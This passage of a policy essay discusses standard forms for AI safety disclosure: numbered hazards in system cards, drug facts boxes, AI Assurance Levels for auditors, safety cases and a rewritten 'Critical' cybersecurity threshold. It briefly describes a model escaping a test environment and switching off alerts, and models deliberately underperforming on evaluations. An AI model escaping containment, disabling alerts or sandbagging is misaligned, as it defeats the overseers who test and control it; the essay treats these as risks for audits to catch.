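A purchaser might get more from the system card that *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Under this proposal, from the software company Red Hat, each known safety hazard would get a number, much as security researchers already number software flaws. In the paper's example, users of a health chatbot find they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The chatbot's developer labels the problem ASH-2025-0142, strengthens its filter and records the fix in version 1.3 of the card. A hospital still running version 1.2 would know that it had the problem. Because software can read the card too, the hospital could automatically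 block any system that had a listed hazard and no fix.

Red Hat has published a template, but no frontier developer appears to use it. No central body exists to assign hazard numbers. The proposal would let each company number its own hazards for now, but acknowledges that this could lead to overlaps and confusion. A company that honestly listed forty hazards might also look worse than a rival that listed none.

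The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let a Commerce Department official prescribe the format of developers' safety reports.

### What drug and chemical labels have achieved

No published trial appears to have tested any of these forms on jurors, directors or purchasers. The best evidence that a standard form can work comes from medicine. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch (2009) designed a "drug facts box," a one-page table showing how many people had each benefit or side effect with the drug and without it. In their two randomized trials, some American adults saw ordinary drug advertisements, and others saw the same advertisements with the box replacing the usual small print.

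In the heartburn drug trial, which had 231 participants, 68% of those who saw the box chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who did not. In the other trial, which had 219, 72% of the box group correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9% of the rest. Most people without the box thought the drug worked better than it did, and 65% overestimated its benefit by a factor of ten or more. Only about half of the people who received the survey returned it, so the participants may have been more careful readers than most, but the differences are still too large to dismiss.

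Chemical safety data sheets are a less encouraging example. American employers have had to keep these sheets for their workers since the 1980s. Studies that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reviewed found that literate workers understood only about 60% of the health and safety information. The sheets were also often inaccurate. In one study, experts checked 150 sheets on health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits, and found that only 11% were accurate on all four.

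Partly because of such findings, OSHA adopted a standard format in 2012, with 16 sections in a fixed order and common warning symbols. A standard format makes facts easier to find but not necessarily easier to understand. Eric Boelhouwer and colleagues (2013) found that adding the symbols to sheets and labels made a significant difference only in some conditions.

A system card is much more like a data sheet than a drug facts box, partly because readers can't tell whether the card is accurate. A drug facts box works because it is short and because drug trials supply its most important numbers, the outcomes for people who did not take the drug. An "AI facts box" on weapons would need the same kind of comparison, such as how many of 100 graduates could complete a harmless stand-in task with the model and how many could without it. Anthropic couldn't fill in that box from its crop-fungus exercise,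 because every team had the model.

### How deeply an auditor has looked

The data sheets suggest that somebody should check a form as well as design it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The level describes how much an auditor saw and so how far an outsider can rely on the conclusion:

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still escape notice |
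|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks, and mostly trusts what the company says | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Stays for years, with full access to models and decisions | Very sophisticated deception |
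| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, down to the computer hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

With this scale, a director could tell which assurances to distrust without understanding the auditor's methods. Suppose Anthropic's weapons filter had lapsed for a weekend. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed the lapse, because the written policy would still have described a working filter, but an AAL-2 auditor who sampled the right logs could have found it.

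Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, since an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. In the case of the Hugging Face breach, for example, an audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, might have found nothing alarming while a more dangerous research model was running inside OpenAI.

The paper very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, and AAL-3 would be very difficult. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens AAL-1 to the outside testing that developers already allow. The embedded evaluations that OpenAI announced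 in November may come closer to AAL-2.

The lead author, Miles Brundage, has a stake in the idea because he founded AVERI to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he explains that the group mainly aims to make audits possible, although it plans some pilots. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, gives outside checks a more modest role. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says they can supplement a company's own process "where appropriate," which leaves the company to decide when that is.

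Some evaluators have begun to set their own terms. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for biological dangers before its release, has adopted AEF-1, a standard it helped write. A juror can understand these terms without knowing virology. SecureBio discloses whether a developer funded the work, reports which versions it could test, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not bad results.

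The FRONTIER Act would add a penalty for poor auditing. Outside verifiers would have to submit their tests and methods to get a license to review the largest developers. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill considers a model adequately protected if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, because there is no common unit for comparing faster drug research with a chance of mass death.

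### Safety cases

Auditors also need an argument to check, but readers of a system card often have to assemble one themselves. A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs. They start with a main claim, break it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and list the evidence and assumptions behind each. At AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all of the developer's safety case.

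Suppose OpenAI had written one before its July tests. The main claim might have been that no model under test could harm anyone outside the company, supported by two smaller claims:

- **The isolated environment will hold.** This assumes that the software has no unknown flaw a model could use. But OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, so a director with no technical training could have asked why anyone would assume that.
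- **If a model escapes, staff will stop it quickly.** The evidence would be how fast staff had responded to earlier alerts, and the alert of June 27 would have been a bad sign.

The layout also shows how much the risk of an uncontrolled escape depends on whether the two protections fail independently. In an invented example, the environment fails in one test out of 100 and staff miss one escape in 20. If those failures are independent, the chance of an uncontrolled escape is one in 2,000. But if a model that gets out can also switch off the alerts, the chance is closer to one in 100. A reviewer can challenge the assumption of independence without rerunning any test.

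A safety case can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had completed the aircraft's safety case not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the manufacturer had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified." The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the document as a formality. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter, more accessible documents, and wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

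AI developers face the same temptation, because each new model resembles one they have already released without a disaster. An outside auditor could help by looking for the open items first. But Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise," and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to let that happen.

### The "Critical" clause, rewritten

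A developer could write the definition, the test and the outside judge into the threshold itself. The argument over whether OpenAI's July models were Critical was largely about words the company had not defined, such as "novel." A replacement clause might read:

> A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it takes full control of at least 5 of the 20 computer systems in the Sealed Systems Test. "Model" includes any number of copies working together, with safeguards off and the best available tools. "Full control" means an administrator's highest level of access, gained through at least one flaw that the system's maker did not know about. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation chooses the systems, keeps them secret from OpenAI and replaces them every six months. All the systems run current, widely used software with every security update installed. The model gets ten attempts of 24 hours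 at each system, and a person may tell it only which system to attack. OpenAI submits each model before anyone in the company uses it, and again whenever the effective computing power behind its training has doubled. The center publishes the score within 14 days. It may also declare a model Critical on other evidence, with written reasons, but may not clear a model that has taken full control of five systems. Within 24 hours of a Critical finding, OpenAI stops training the model and any model built from it, until the center confirms that the safeguards in Schedule A are working.

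The test and the numbers are invented, though METR also uses each doubling of effective computing power as a point for testing.

A judge could find a breach of this clause by checking whether OpenAI failed to submit the model on time or to stop training within a day, without deciding how dangerous the model was. If the clause were in the framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could sue over either failure. OpenAI also couldn't settle a doubt about the score in its own favor, because the center would decide.

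The July dispute might still have happened, but it would have been shorter. OpenAI would have had to submit the research model before using it. If the model had scored three and then broken into Hugging Face, someone would still have had to decide whether that made it Critical. But someone outside the company would have made that decision and published the reasons.

The new clause also has considerable drawbacks. A model that tricked an employee into revealing a password would score zero because it used no software flaw, and the clause would cover that case only if the center used its discretion. Scores would also depend partly on luck. A model able to take control of 40% of all such systems would score below five about 5% of the time, and one able to take control of only 15% would score five or more about 17% of the time. The second error would halt a company's main project over a model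 well below the intended threshold. Testing on more systems would reduce both errors but make the test slower and more expensive.

OpenAI could no longer improve the test on its own, as it did when it suspected that Astra had already seen the material in one of its tests. The public would have to trust a secret test. The center may not want the job, or a future administration may weaken it. I think the arrangement is still worthwhile for a threshold that is supposed to stop development, because a company under pressure to continue shouldn't be the only one interpreting it.

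### What standards could make worse

A standard can lock in a definition before anyone knows enough to write a good one. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic's policy can change several times in a year. A standard based on the threshold names in Anthropic's 2025 policy would already be out of date. The usual solution is to number each version and set a date for reviewing it. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1," and the FRONTIER Act would require officials to review their minimum rules for frameworks every year. Keeping the definitions in the main document and the tests in a separate schedule would also help, because new tests could then be added without reopening the argument about what "full control" means.

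Developers may also be tempted to cheat on any published test. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks secret and compares scores on those with scores on the tasks it shares. If a model got 80% on the shared tasks and 50% on the secret ones, the developer had probably trained it on the shared tasks. This comparison wouldn't catch a model that deliberately did badly, because it could do badly on both sets. At AAL-2, auditors would look for deliberate underperformance by examining the inside of the model, but the methods for doing this are still immature.

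Lawyers will object that precise statements are easier to sue over, as Cruise found after calling its cars "Level 4." Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that readers may treat a documented hazard as proof of negligence. But if every large developer had to fill in the same fields, leaving one blank would itself be a breach, and a company would no longer be at a disadvantage for being candid. Legislators could also bar plaintiffs from using some entries to prove fault, but injured people would then lose evidence they might need.

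A simple grade can also reassure people more than it should. AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are especially easy to misread, because a higher number means a deeper check, not a safer company. An AAL-3 audit could conclude that the safeguards are terrible. In Anthropic's older AI Safety Levels, a higher number meant a more dangerous model, so a director could easily confuse ASL-3 with AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues discovered late in their work that others had already used both the name and the abbreviation AAL for something else.

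People can read too much into a simple verdict such as drug approval. In a survey of 2,944 American adults, Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) found that 39% wrongly believed that the Food and Drug Administration approves only "extremely effective" drugs. Participants also chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to prevent heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. Without an explanation, 59% chose the first. A short note that lower cholesterol doesn't always mean fewer heart attacks raised that to 71%. A similar note beside every assurance level, explaining what the auditor could not have detected, would take almost no effort to add, though some readers would still misunderstand the level.
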